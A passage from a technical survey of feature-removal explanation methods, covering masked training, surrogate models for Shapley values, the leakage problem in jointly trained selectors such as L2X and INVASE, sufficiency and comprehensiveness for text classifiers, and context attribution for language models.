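The first term is the entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when only $x_S$ is known, and no network can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when $f_y=p(y\mid x_S)$ for every mask with nonzero probability. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the same argument gives the conditional mean of the outcome.

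The proof describes the best possible function, which a real network only approximates. How often each mask occurs does not change the ideal output, but it does affect how well the network approximates it. If each of 196 patches is kept with probability one half, about 96% of the masks keep between 84 and 112 patches, and the network almost never trains on inputs with ten patches or with 190. Covert and colleagues therefore first draw the number of remaining features, with every number equally likely, and then choose which features remain.

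### Masks that give away the answer

If the mask depends on the data, the best output is $p(y\mid x_S, M=m)$, which conditions on the mask as well as the visible inputs. Suppose a program hides the cough entry of every patient who has flu and the fever entry of everyone else. A network trained on these records could diagnose every patient correctly using only which entry was missing.

INVASE trains two networks together. A selector receives the complete input and chooses which features to keep, and a predictor receives only those, with the rest replaced by zeros. The chosen features serve as the explanation. But since the choice depends on the complete input, it can carry information about the hidden features, and Covert and colleagues warn that the predictor may then fail to approximate the conditional prediction.

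Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how far this can go. They tested L2X, which also trains a selector and a predictor together, on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly when it could keep only one pixel per image. One pixel doesn't contain that much information about a digit, so the selector had in effect classified the complete image and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough for such a code when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

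Jethani and colleagues proposed evaluating selections with a separate predictor, EVAL-X, trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. Because these masks are independent of the image, the predictor cannot learn to infer the digit from which pixels were kept. EVAL-X classified only 11.4% of digits correctly from the pixels L2X selected, which is close to chance. For INVASE's selections, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X. The same group's explanation method, REAL-X, trains its selector against a predictor of the EVAL-X type, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. A control version that used the same optimisation procedure but trained the selector and predictor jointly fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, so the independent masks account for most of the difference between REAL-X and INVASE.

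Joint training can also produce explanations that omit an important feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector with access to the troponin value can keep only the appropriate image, and the predictor can infer from that choice whether troponin was abnormal. Troponin then never appears in the explanation, although it affects every prediction. In three synthetic data sets with one feature of this kind, L2X selected it in 24 to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47%, while REAL-X always did. However, irrelevant features made up as much as 11% of REAL-X's selections, compared with at most 3% of INVASE's.

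Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This tests whether the selections look sensible to doctors, so it is weaker evidence than the EVAL-X results about what the network used.

### Zeros that are also measurements

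Independent masks are not enough if the replacement value also occurs in the data. Suppose half of all patients have a test result of 0 and a 10% risk of some disease, while the other half have a result of 1 and a 50% risk. Training hides the result half the time and enters a 0. A quarter of all training records then contain a genuine 0, and half contain a 0 that means "hidden". The right predictions are 10% for the genuine zeros and 30%, the overall rate, for the hidden results. A network that receives only the 0 cannot separate them, and its best output is

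$$\frac{0.25\times 10\%+0.5\times 30\%}{0.75}\approx 23\%,$$

which is wrong for both groups. The damage extends to complete inputs, since a patient with a measured 0 also gets the 23%.

In their experiments on census records, Covert and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing hidden values with −1, which never occurred in the data. They also gave the network the mask, which improved the results. For images of digits, they still replaced hidden pixels with zeros, although zero is also the background colour, and added the mask as an extra image channel.

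### Adding masked inputs after training

Most networks that people want to explain have already been trained on complete inputs. For these, one can train a second network $g$, called a surrogate, to reproduce the outputs of the original $f$ when some features are hidden. The labels play no part. The loss is the mismatch between the two outputs,

$$E_{X}\,E_{M}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,g(X\odot M,\,M)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

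and by the same reasoning as before, the ideal surrogate outputs $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. This is the average that Lundberg and Lee wanted for SHAP and found too hard to compute. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, proposed learning it directly in this way. As an alternative, they trained a generative model to produce realistic values for the hidden features and averaged $f$ over them, which is more flexible but, by their account, less accurate and less stable.

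Covert and colleagues offer a general argument for this average. They argue that predictions from partial information should be consistent, under the laws of probability, with predictions from complete information. They prove that, for any given data distribution, the only subset function that meets this requirement is the conditional average under that distribution. As they acknowledge, filling in a fixed value also meets the requirement, but for an imaginary population in which the hidden features always have that value. The theorem therefore supports using the surrogate only if one already accepts that the real data distribution is the one that matters.

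### Shapley values for vision transformers

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applied this approach to large image classifiers. A vision transformer divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each as a vector. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted average of all the others. Setting the removed patches' weights to zero keeps their information from reaching the rest, so no replacement colour is needed. But an ordinary transformer was not trained on partial images, so its output may still be unreliable.

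They used photographs from ten ImageNet classes (ImageNette, with 9,469 training images), X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal (MURA, about 33,000) and photographs of 37 breeds of pet. For each data set, they trained a classifier on complete images, then fine-tuned a copy of it as a surrogate on images with some patches hidden, choosing the number of visible patches uniformly at random. They compared this with five ways of removing patches without fine-tuning, including setting pixels to zero and substituting random patches from other images.

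Most of the methods stayed close to the original predictions while fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, the fine-tuned networks stayed closest, while those without fine-tuning diverged. Fine-tuning minimised the same KL divergence that was used to measure closeness, so some advantage was expected, but accuracy against the true labels showed the same pattern. More surprisingly, zeroing patches worked about as well as masking attention after fine-tuning. Once a network has learned to recognise removed patches, the method of removal seems to matter little.

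The surrogate provides $v(S)$ for any subset, but an exact Shapley value would need all $10^{59}$ of them. Covert, Kim and Lee therefore trained a third network, the explainer, which takes the complete image and outputs a score $\phi_i$ for each patch and each class. It learns by minimising

$$E_{X,Y}\,E_S\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset),$$

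where a subset of $k$ out of $d$ patches has a probability proportional to $(k-1)!\,(d-k-1)!$. This is the weighted fit that Lundberg and Lee had shown to yield Shapley values, except that one network now does it for all images at once. The training data contain no Shapley values.

The flu example shows why the fit works. Fever alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, and cough alone raises it to 0.30, so scores of 0.30 for fever and 0.20 for cough fit these two subsets best. These scores sum to 0.50, but the constraint requires 0.70. Adding half of the 0.20 difference to each score minimizes the squared error and gives 0.40 and 0.30, which are the Shapley values. The explainer also satisfies the constraint by adding an equal correction to all 196 scores.

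Covert, Kim and Lee prove that the average distance between the explainer's scores and the true Shapley values is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$ is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Lowering the loss therefore tightens the limit on the error. But nobody knows $\mathcal L^*$ in practice, so the bound doesn't say how large the error is. By a direct comparison, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method, with 120,000 model evaluations for each image. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for the photographs and 60 for the X-rays on two graphics cards, after which an explanation takes a single pass through the network.

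Two tests compare the learned scores with other methods. Deletion removes patches in order, starting with the highest score, and averages the probability of the true class along the way. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Insertion adds the patches in the same order, and a higher average is better. Among the methods in the table, RISE scores a patch by averaging the network's output over random masks that leave the patch visible, and LRP passes the output backwards through the layers according to fixed rules. The results are averages over 1,000 test images from each data set.

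| Method | Deletion, photographs | Deletion, X-rays | Insertion, photographs | Insertion, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.967 | 0.900 |
| Plain gradients | 0.808 | 0.537 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.969 | 0.926 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.930 | 0.796 | 0.967 | 0.897 |
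| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.849 |

On photographs, deleting patches by their leave-one-out scores was only slightly better than deleting them at random. This fits the earlier result for duplicate features, because one patch of a large object rarely matters while its neighbours remain. The learned scores had a larger advantage in explaining classes other than the true one, where their correlation with the actual changes in output was 0.67, compared with 0.29 for the best of the other methods.

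The comparison favours the learned scores in some ways. The surrogate that provided $v(S)$ for training the explainer also produced the outputs in the test. In addition, RISE and leave-one-out removed patches by setting pixels to zero, whereas the test masked the attention. Covert, Kim and Lee addressed the first problem by repeating a version of the test with a separate classifier, trained directly on labels and random masks as in EVAL-X, and the learned scores again came first. The learned scores did worse than several other methods when a classifier was retrained on images with each method's top patches deleted. Covert, Kim and Lee attribute this to leakage, because the shape of the deleted region can reveal the object. When they removed the network's information about patch positions, the learned scores led again, but only when few patches were missing.

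Researchers have since applied masked surrogates more widely. *shapr* (2025), a software package for tabular data, fits one regression to all subsets, with the mask making up half of its input. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same design and compares it with fitting a separate regression for each subset, which can be tailored to the subset but requires too much computation as the number of features grows. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses a masked surrogate to train a fast explainer for a broader family of weighted Shapley values.

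Other work tries to avoid using a surrogate. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces $v(S)$ in the explainer's loss with the output for one random example that matches the known features. This output is a noisy estimate of $v(S)$, but the noise averages out under squared error, and the paper proves that the ideal explainer still gives exact Shapley values. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses one network as both classifier and explainer, and the network's prediction is the sum of its attribution scores. The network predicted significantly better when training replaced hidden features with a fixed baseline than when it averaged over values from other examples.

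### A copy that the model ignores

The main objection to all these methods is that conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. If a model computes $f=x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, each feature gets half the credit. The marginal approach, which fills in hidden values regardless of the known ones and is the default in the SHAP software, gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

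Researchers describe the choice as one between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. Covert et al. cite Janzing et al. (2019) for the potential benefits of the marginal approach, and Frye et al. refer to Chen et al. (2020) for an overview of the debate.

Frye and colleagues defend the conditional approach by questioning what it means for a model to use a feature. In the two-feature example, the marginal approach explains the models $x_1$ and $3x_1-2x_2$ differently only because it evaluates them on input combinations that never occur, such as $x_1=2$ with $x_2=-1$. The conditional approach gives both models the same explanation, which Frye and colleagues say reflects dependence on a feature's "information content" rather than on the model's algebra.

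They tested this by training a network to predict high incomes from census records, then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the records. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks' conditional scores were nearly the same. A network can stop depending directly on one column and recover the same information from others. Ordinary training doesn't constrain a network's outputs for unrealistic inputs, so a developer can deliberately shape those outputs to make an explanation misleading.

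Someone auditing a loan model therefore needs both the marginal and the conditional score. The decisions can still carry information about sex when its marginal score is zero. A conditional score above zero doesn't prove discrimination, because sex may only be correlated with a legitimate feature that the model uses.

Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal scores can fail at the task they are meant for. They generated examples with 20 features that normally agree with one another, up to noise, and outliers in which the first five disagree with the rest. A detector found every outlier, but the marginal Shapley values failed to give the top five scores to the five disagreeing features in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The marginal procedure mixes features from different examples, which breaks their agreement and creates new outliers. The conditional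 values made far fewer mistakes. This is a strong argument against the marginal approach when correlations are what the model detects, but a weaker one when the model's features are nearly independent.

Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no columns about other drugs, then 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the columns. The average gain in accuracy from adding each column, measured across these forests, agreed with its conditional score for the original forest. The conditional scores therefore measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, as they intended, but a critic could reply that one can then learn this from the data without examining the original forest.

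The dispute depends on whether the unrealistic combinations can ever occur. If two columns are copies by definition, which one the model reads has no practical effect. But it matters a great deal if the columns come from two instruments and one can fail, and conditional scores would not show that a model depends entirely on the first instrument. The surrogate removes the ambiguity between equally accurate models by discarding their differences outside the data.

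### Which network the scores explain

Another concern is that the scores come from $g$ rather than the deployed network $f$. How much this matters depends on how $g$ was trained to handle masked inputs. Suppose 40% of patients with a fever have flu, but $f$ gives them an average probability of 0.6. Given only the fever, a surrogate trained on the outputs of $f$ should output 0.6, which preserves the error an auditor would want to find. A network trained on the labels, like EVAL-X, should output 0.4. Covert, Kim and Lee accordingly describe the predictions of their separate evaluator as "disconnected from the original model".

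A surrogate trained on the right outputs still makes errors, which affect the scores. Its output for a complete image may differ from that of $f$, making the scores add up to the wrong total, but this difference is easy to measure. Errors on partial images are harder to find, because checking for them requires averaging $f$ over realistic values of the hidden patches, which is the calculation the surrogate was meant to replace. The check is feasible with few features. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset and found similar results, though this tested how well EVAL-X approximates the labels rather than another network.

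The gap disappears if the classifier is trained on masked inputs from the start, because the same network then makes the predictions and supplies $v(S)$. Covert, Kim and Lee obtained similar results with such a classifier. This approach doesn't help explain a network already in use, and training with masking may change the classifier's accuracy on complete inputs.

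## Text classifiers trained on sentences with most words removed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal trained text classifiers on both complete texts and texts with half or more of the words removed. They measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on complete texts, and how the training changed two scores that researchers often use to judge explanations.

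### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Both scores apply to an explanation that consists of a set of words $E$, usually the words that an attribution method ranks highest. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and $f_{\hat y}$ the probability it gives to that class. Sufficiency is the drop in this probability when only the words in $E$ remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed and the rest remain:

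$$\mathrm{Suff}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_E),\qquad \mathrm{Comp}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus E}).$$

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, 0.85 when only the word "superb" remains, and 0.40 when only "superb" is removed. The explanation "superb" then has a sufficiency of 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and a comprehensiveness of 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40).

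The two scores can disagree when features are redundant. In the mask-aware model with two duplicate features, keeping only $x_1$ preserves the prediction, so the sufficiency of $x_1$ is zero, which is ideal. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the prediction unchanged, because $x_2$ supplies the same information, so its comprehensiveness is zero too, which is poor.

Hase and colleagues average each score over several explanation sizes. For sufficiency they keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, and for comprehensiveness they remove the same percentages. They report both scores in percentage points. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident given only the kept words than given the whole text.

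### Five ways to remove a word

The scores depend on the method of removing words, and Hase and colleagues compared five. Slicing out deletes the words and closes the gaps. Two others replace each word with a mask symbol or a vector of zeros, respectively. Attention masking leaves the text unchanged but stops the network from attending to the removed words, as in the vision transformers. Marginalising uses a language model to fill the gaps and averages the classifier's predictions over ten completed texts, which approximates the conditional expectation behind SHAP.

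Hase and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language networks pretrained on large amounts of text to guess words hidden behind a mask symbol. This symbol does not normally appear in fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task. They fine-tuned each network with ten random seeds on each of two data sets. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The researchers then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words and measured the accuracy.

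For networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the mask symbol and attention masking worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on SST-2, and marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Marginalising's poor result is surprising because the method gives the classifier complete texts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten randomly masked versions of each text. Even if every version hides 80% of the words, about 89% of the text's words appear in at least one version. Marginalising was too slow to repeat for ten versions, so they used only one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against averaging over plausible replacements.

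Hase and colleagues then changed the training by adding a second copy of every example to each batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. They argue that keeping the label is reasonable even when the missing words include the "not" that determined it. The network can detect that words are missing, so the best it can do is give a calibrated probability based on the words it has, which is the conditional prediction described earlier.

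Hase and colleagues trained BERT this way on SNLI with every removal method except marginalising. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the methods almost disappeared. The only significant difference left was 2.2 points, between attention masking and zero vectors when 80% of the words were missing. The vision transformers showed the same pattern. However, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar attribution scores, and Hase and colleagues did not compare the scores across removal methods.

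Training on sentences with most words removed slightly lowered accuracy on complete texts, by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on questions about clinical trials, and accuracy on one data set rose by 0.06 points. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but accuracy fell on five of the six data sets, so the drop is probably real.

### What determines the output for a mask symbol

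Many researchers had worried about using inputs unlike a network's training data to explain it. Hase and colleagues regard an argument by Hooker and colleagues (2019) as the most concrete version of this concern. Hooker and colleagues argued that if a network does worse after features are removed, it is hard to tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input is responsible.

Hase and colleagues reply that, for one fixed model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output. A model trained on such inputs might have given a different output, but it would have been a different model.

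This reply is correct but incomplete. Replacing a word both removes information and inserts a strange symbol, and a reader of the explanation cares about the first effect. Hase and colleagues raise a similar concern by asking what people expect from an explanation. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys a different kind of information from what people think it conveys. People expect a word's high score to reflect what the model has learned from data about that word, not the random seed or the model's starting assumptions, such as its initial weights and the strength of its regularisation.

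In their example, a BERT model learns to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary of positive and negative words. Removing the word leaves only a mask symbol, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with the same number, $f(\text{mask})$. But the mask symbol never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the data did not determine this number.

Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one seed leads to an output of 0.50 for the mask symbol, "superb" gets a score of 0.45. If another seed leads to 0.90, the score is 0.05, although both models may classify every word in the dictionary identically. Now suppose 60% of the dictionary's words are positive and training sometimes hides the word. The loss is then lowest when $f(\text{mask})=0.60$, whatever the seed, and "superb" gets a score of 0.35. This score measures how much more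 likely a positive label is for "superb" than for an unknown word. The same argument applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since both use outputs for masked texts.

### Why explanations score worse after masked training

Many explanations score worse once the model can handle missing words. The table gives results for BERT on SNLI. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps a word in each set for one outside it, keeping a swap only if the score improves.

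| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

Random search finds sets of words that make the model with ordinary training slightly more confident than the full text does, but even the best sets it finds leave the model with masked training 15 points less confident. An SNLI example has about 25 tokens (words or parts of words), so keeping 5% of them leaves two. Two tokens rarely settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a model that makes good use of missing-feature information should have low confidence. Ordinary training doesn't encourage low confidence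 on such fragments, so the model's outputs for them can be extreme, and a search through hundreds of fragments will probably find one that produces a probability near 1.

Hase and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they seem easier to explain. Their explanations score well partly because of behaviour that nobody intended and that the models did not learn from the data. The scores are still useful for comparing explanations of the same model, but if one model scores better than another, that doesn't show its explanations are more trustworthy.

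On the other data sets, the sufficiency of random search changed much less, though its comprehensiveness fell on all of them, by up to 24 points. Integrated gradients improved in sufficiency on all five data sets in the main comparison. Hase and colleagues used a text of mask symbols as its baseline, so it may have improved because masked training made the model's output on that text meaningful. The training data still did not include the points between the baseline and the input, where each word is partly a mask symbol.

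Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, even though both used the same number of model evaluations. Other attribution scores could have the same problem, since a ranking of individual words need not show which words work well together.

De Cao and colleagues criticize the search for the best set. Their example is a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer can return a single 8, even though the model counts all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault rather than the search. Robustness to missing features would also help here, at least if the score uses the model's confidence. If the whole sequence is a single 8, the answer is certain, but an 8 among many unknown digits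 is only weak evidence that 8s outnumber 1s.

Hase and colleagues did not show that masked training eliminates the influence of the random seed, and they say they cannot guarantee that it does. They trained ten models per data set but report average scores and do not test whether explanations of models trained with different seeds highlight the same words in the same text. Even if these explanations still differed after masked training, the models might have learned to rely on different words, which an explanation should reveal. Distinguishing this from arbitrary behaviour on masked inputs would require comparing the models' outputs on those inputs with the best possible predictions.

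The training also differed from how explanations work, because it removed words at random, whereas an explanation removes carefully chosen words. The researchers briefly tried training on real explanations, but this took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the model learned. The resulting models sometimes scored much like ordinary ones, which suggested that they were less robust than models trained on random masks.

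### Masking any share of the words

Hase and colleagues trained on complete texts and on texts with at least half the words missing, but measuring comprehensiveness also requires predictions on texts missing only 5 or 10% of their words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, cover the whole range. They leave half of each batch complete. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 100%, then use it as the probability of replacing each token with the mask symbol. They choose which version of the model to keep using two copies of the validation data, one complete and one masked.

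Madsen and colleagues applied this method to two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 data sets, with five seeds each. On average, the models performed no worse on complete texts than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Training needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger network sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering tasks. When they masked every example instead of half, performance on complete texts dropped and training failed more often.

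The best possible prediction for a partly masked text is usually unknown. But if every word is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common class. Models with masked training reached this baseline. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which is the same problem as in the single-word sentiment example, on a larger scale. The test checks only which class the model chooses, so a model could pass while being far too confident in the most common class.

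Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF to check whether partly masked texts were out of distribution for the network. They first ran the network on validation texts and recorded the distribution of each internal value's maximum over the positions in a text. For a new text, the test measures how extreme each maximum is relative to its recorded distribution, then combines the results into one p-value, correcting for the thousands of comparisons. A p-value below 5% indicates that the text is out of distribution.

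The test texts were masked in the order given by each attribution method, because removing the most important words might create stranger inputs than removing random ones. Only the models with masked training consistently passed the test for differences between the masked texts and the validation texts. This test can reject texts that a model handles correctly, as it did with fully masked texts from one synthetic data set. A model can also pass and still make wrong predictions, because the test only looks for differences from the validation texts.

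After these checks, Madsen and colleagues measured faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the masked text, masked another 10%, and repeated this until every token was masked. If the explanation identifies the important words, the model's performance should fall faster than when words are masked in random order. Recalculating the scores accounts for redundancy, because once one of two duplicate words is masked, the other can receive a higher score.

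The table shows the average gap between the two performance curves, in percentage points, for the smaller RoBERTa. Higher values are better. SST-2 is the film-review data set. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in RTE whether one sentence follows from another. bAbI-2 contains synthetic stories with questions. All the methods except gradient size distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it. Beam search searches directly for the masking order that degrades the prediction most.

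| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 12.7 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 45.6 | 51.3 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out does very well here, although it was barely better than chance for image patches. Recalculating the scores may partly explain the difference, and a single word can also matter more than a single patch of a large object. But the test favours leave-one-out and beam search, because both choose words by masking them and the test then masks the same words. Madsen and colleagues expected these methods to benefit from a model that supports masking.

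They also claim that masked training makes the explanations themselves more faithful. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not measure faithfulness for models with ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the measurement would be invalid because masked inputs are out of distribution for those models. Instead, they compare their results with an earlier benchmark that retrains the model after each deletion, and the gradient-based methods score higher on the models trained with masking. They acknowledge that this comparison involves different models and that the benchmark has problems of its own.

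### Removing sentences from a language model's context

Masked training is easiest for models like RoBERTa, whose pretraining already includes a mask symbol. The large language models behind chatbots learn to predict the next token instead. Madsen and colleagues leave masking support for these models to future work. Current methods for explaining them usually delete whole sentences or passages from their input.

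An assistant may answer a question with the help of retrieved articles, which form its context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define context attribution as scoring each part of the context by its contribution to the answer. They hold the answer $R$ fixed and measure how likely the model would have been to write it from a reduced context:

$$f(v)=p(R\mid \text{the sentences with } v_i=1,\ \text{the question}).$$

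ContextCite applies LIME's random removals and linear fit to sentences. It keeps each sentence with probability one half and fits $\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which is easier to fit than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences had much influence. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

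Random selections also handle duplicates better than leave-one-out does. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the transformed output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The output is always 1 when the first sentence is present, and it is 1 half the time when the first is absent, because the second is present half the time. Without the penalty, the linear fit gives each sentence a score of $1-0.5=0.5$, while leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. The penalty reduces both scores equally.

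Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that deleting sentences, rather than replacing them with a placeholder, is a design choice. An article with a sentence missing is still ordinary text, so deletion is probably less disruptive than an unfamiliar symbol. But deleting half the sentences at random can leave a "she" without a referent, and the procedure doesn't train the model for such texts. The model also gets no sign that sentences are missing, so it may treat a shortened article as complete, much as a hospital model may treat a zero entered for a missing value as a measurement.

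Later work has tried to reduce the number of model runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removals, and also attributes answers to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error $\varepsilon$ using $O(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon)$ runs, regardless of the length of the context. The guarantee applies only as far as real models have a property called stability.

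Another limit is that commercial services typically don't provide the probabilities that leave-one-out needs, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), a study of how redundant context affects attribution. Outsiders therefore cannot apply these tests directly to many widely used models.

### When the model already knows the answer

A language model can also answer using facts it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page for a programming library. The page correctly states that a certain command works in an older version, and the model's answer includes this fact. But if the model had already learned the fact in training, removing the page doesn't change the answer, so the page gets a score near zero even though it supports the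 answer.

Memory acts like a duplicate feature that nobody can remove. If the context contains duplicate sentences, deleting both makes the answer less likely. But a model that remembers the answer may still give it when the context is empty, in which case $v(\emptyset)$ is already high. Shapley values then can't give the context much credit either, because they divide only the difference between $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$.

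Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with six passages of context, three from that collection and three based on documents not used in fine-tuning. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning.

The rankings changed considerably. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.3. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. Noise in the methods and other effects of fine-tuning may explain part of the change, and a model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would have been a useful comparison.

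They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, assuming that removing a familiar passage would have little effect. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether the change in rankings is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score after the model has learned the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, define the score as a measure of what caused the model to write the answer, so a low score can correctly mean that the model did not need the passage. They distinguish this from corroboration, which is whether a passage supports the answer. Someone checking an answer needs the supporting passage even if the model could have answered without it, so a removal score alone is a poor basis for choosing citations.

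Trinh and colleagues also adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to measure correct answers instead of confidence. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains with only the top passages, and how much is lost without them. For the largest model, the top three passages chosen by the TracLLM method preserved the entire gain, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. The other three passages could evidently supply much of the same information, so reporting either number alone would have been misleading.

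A model that can answer without a passage may still use the passage when it is present. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When both were sufficient, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. They were less accurate when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so they may partly rely on superficial cues. If the classifiers are right in most cases, though, the language models resemble the two-feature model that reads $x_1$ whenever it is present, and an error in the passage could change an answer that removing the passage would not.

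## Image classifiers with patches removed

Many image classifiers accept only a complete grid of pixels, so a patch can't be cut out of an image the way a word can be deleted from a sentence. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at every position. The filter needs a number for every pixel it covers, so the removed pixels have to be replaced with other values, and those values change the sums. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs zero everywhere on an evenly lit wall with a brightness of 0.6. Blacking out a square of the wall makes the filter output −0.6 along the square's left edge and 0.6 along its right edge, so the later layers receive two strong edges that don't belong to any object.

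A vision transformer doesn't need a complete grid, because after its first step it works on a set of patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), uses this property to remove patches without replacing them. Each of the 196 patches, 16 × 16 pixels in size, has its own vector, called a token, to which the network adds a code for the patch's position. The explainer then deletes the tokens of the unwanted patches. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes and pass through the attention layers as usual. If $S$ is the set of remaining tokens, attention updates token $i$ with

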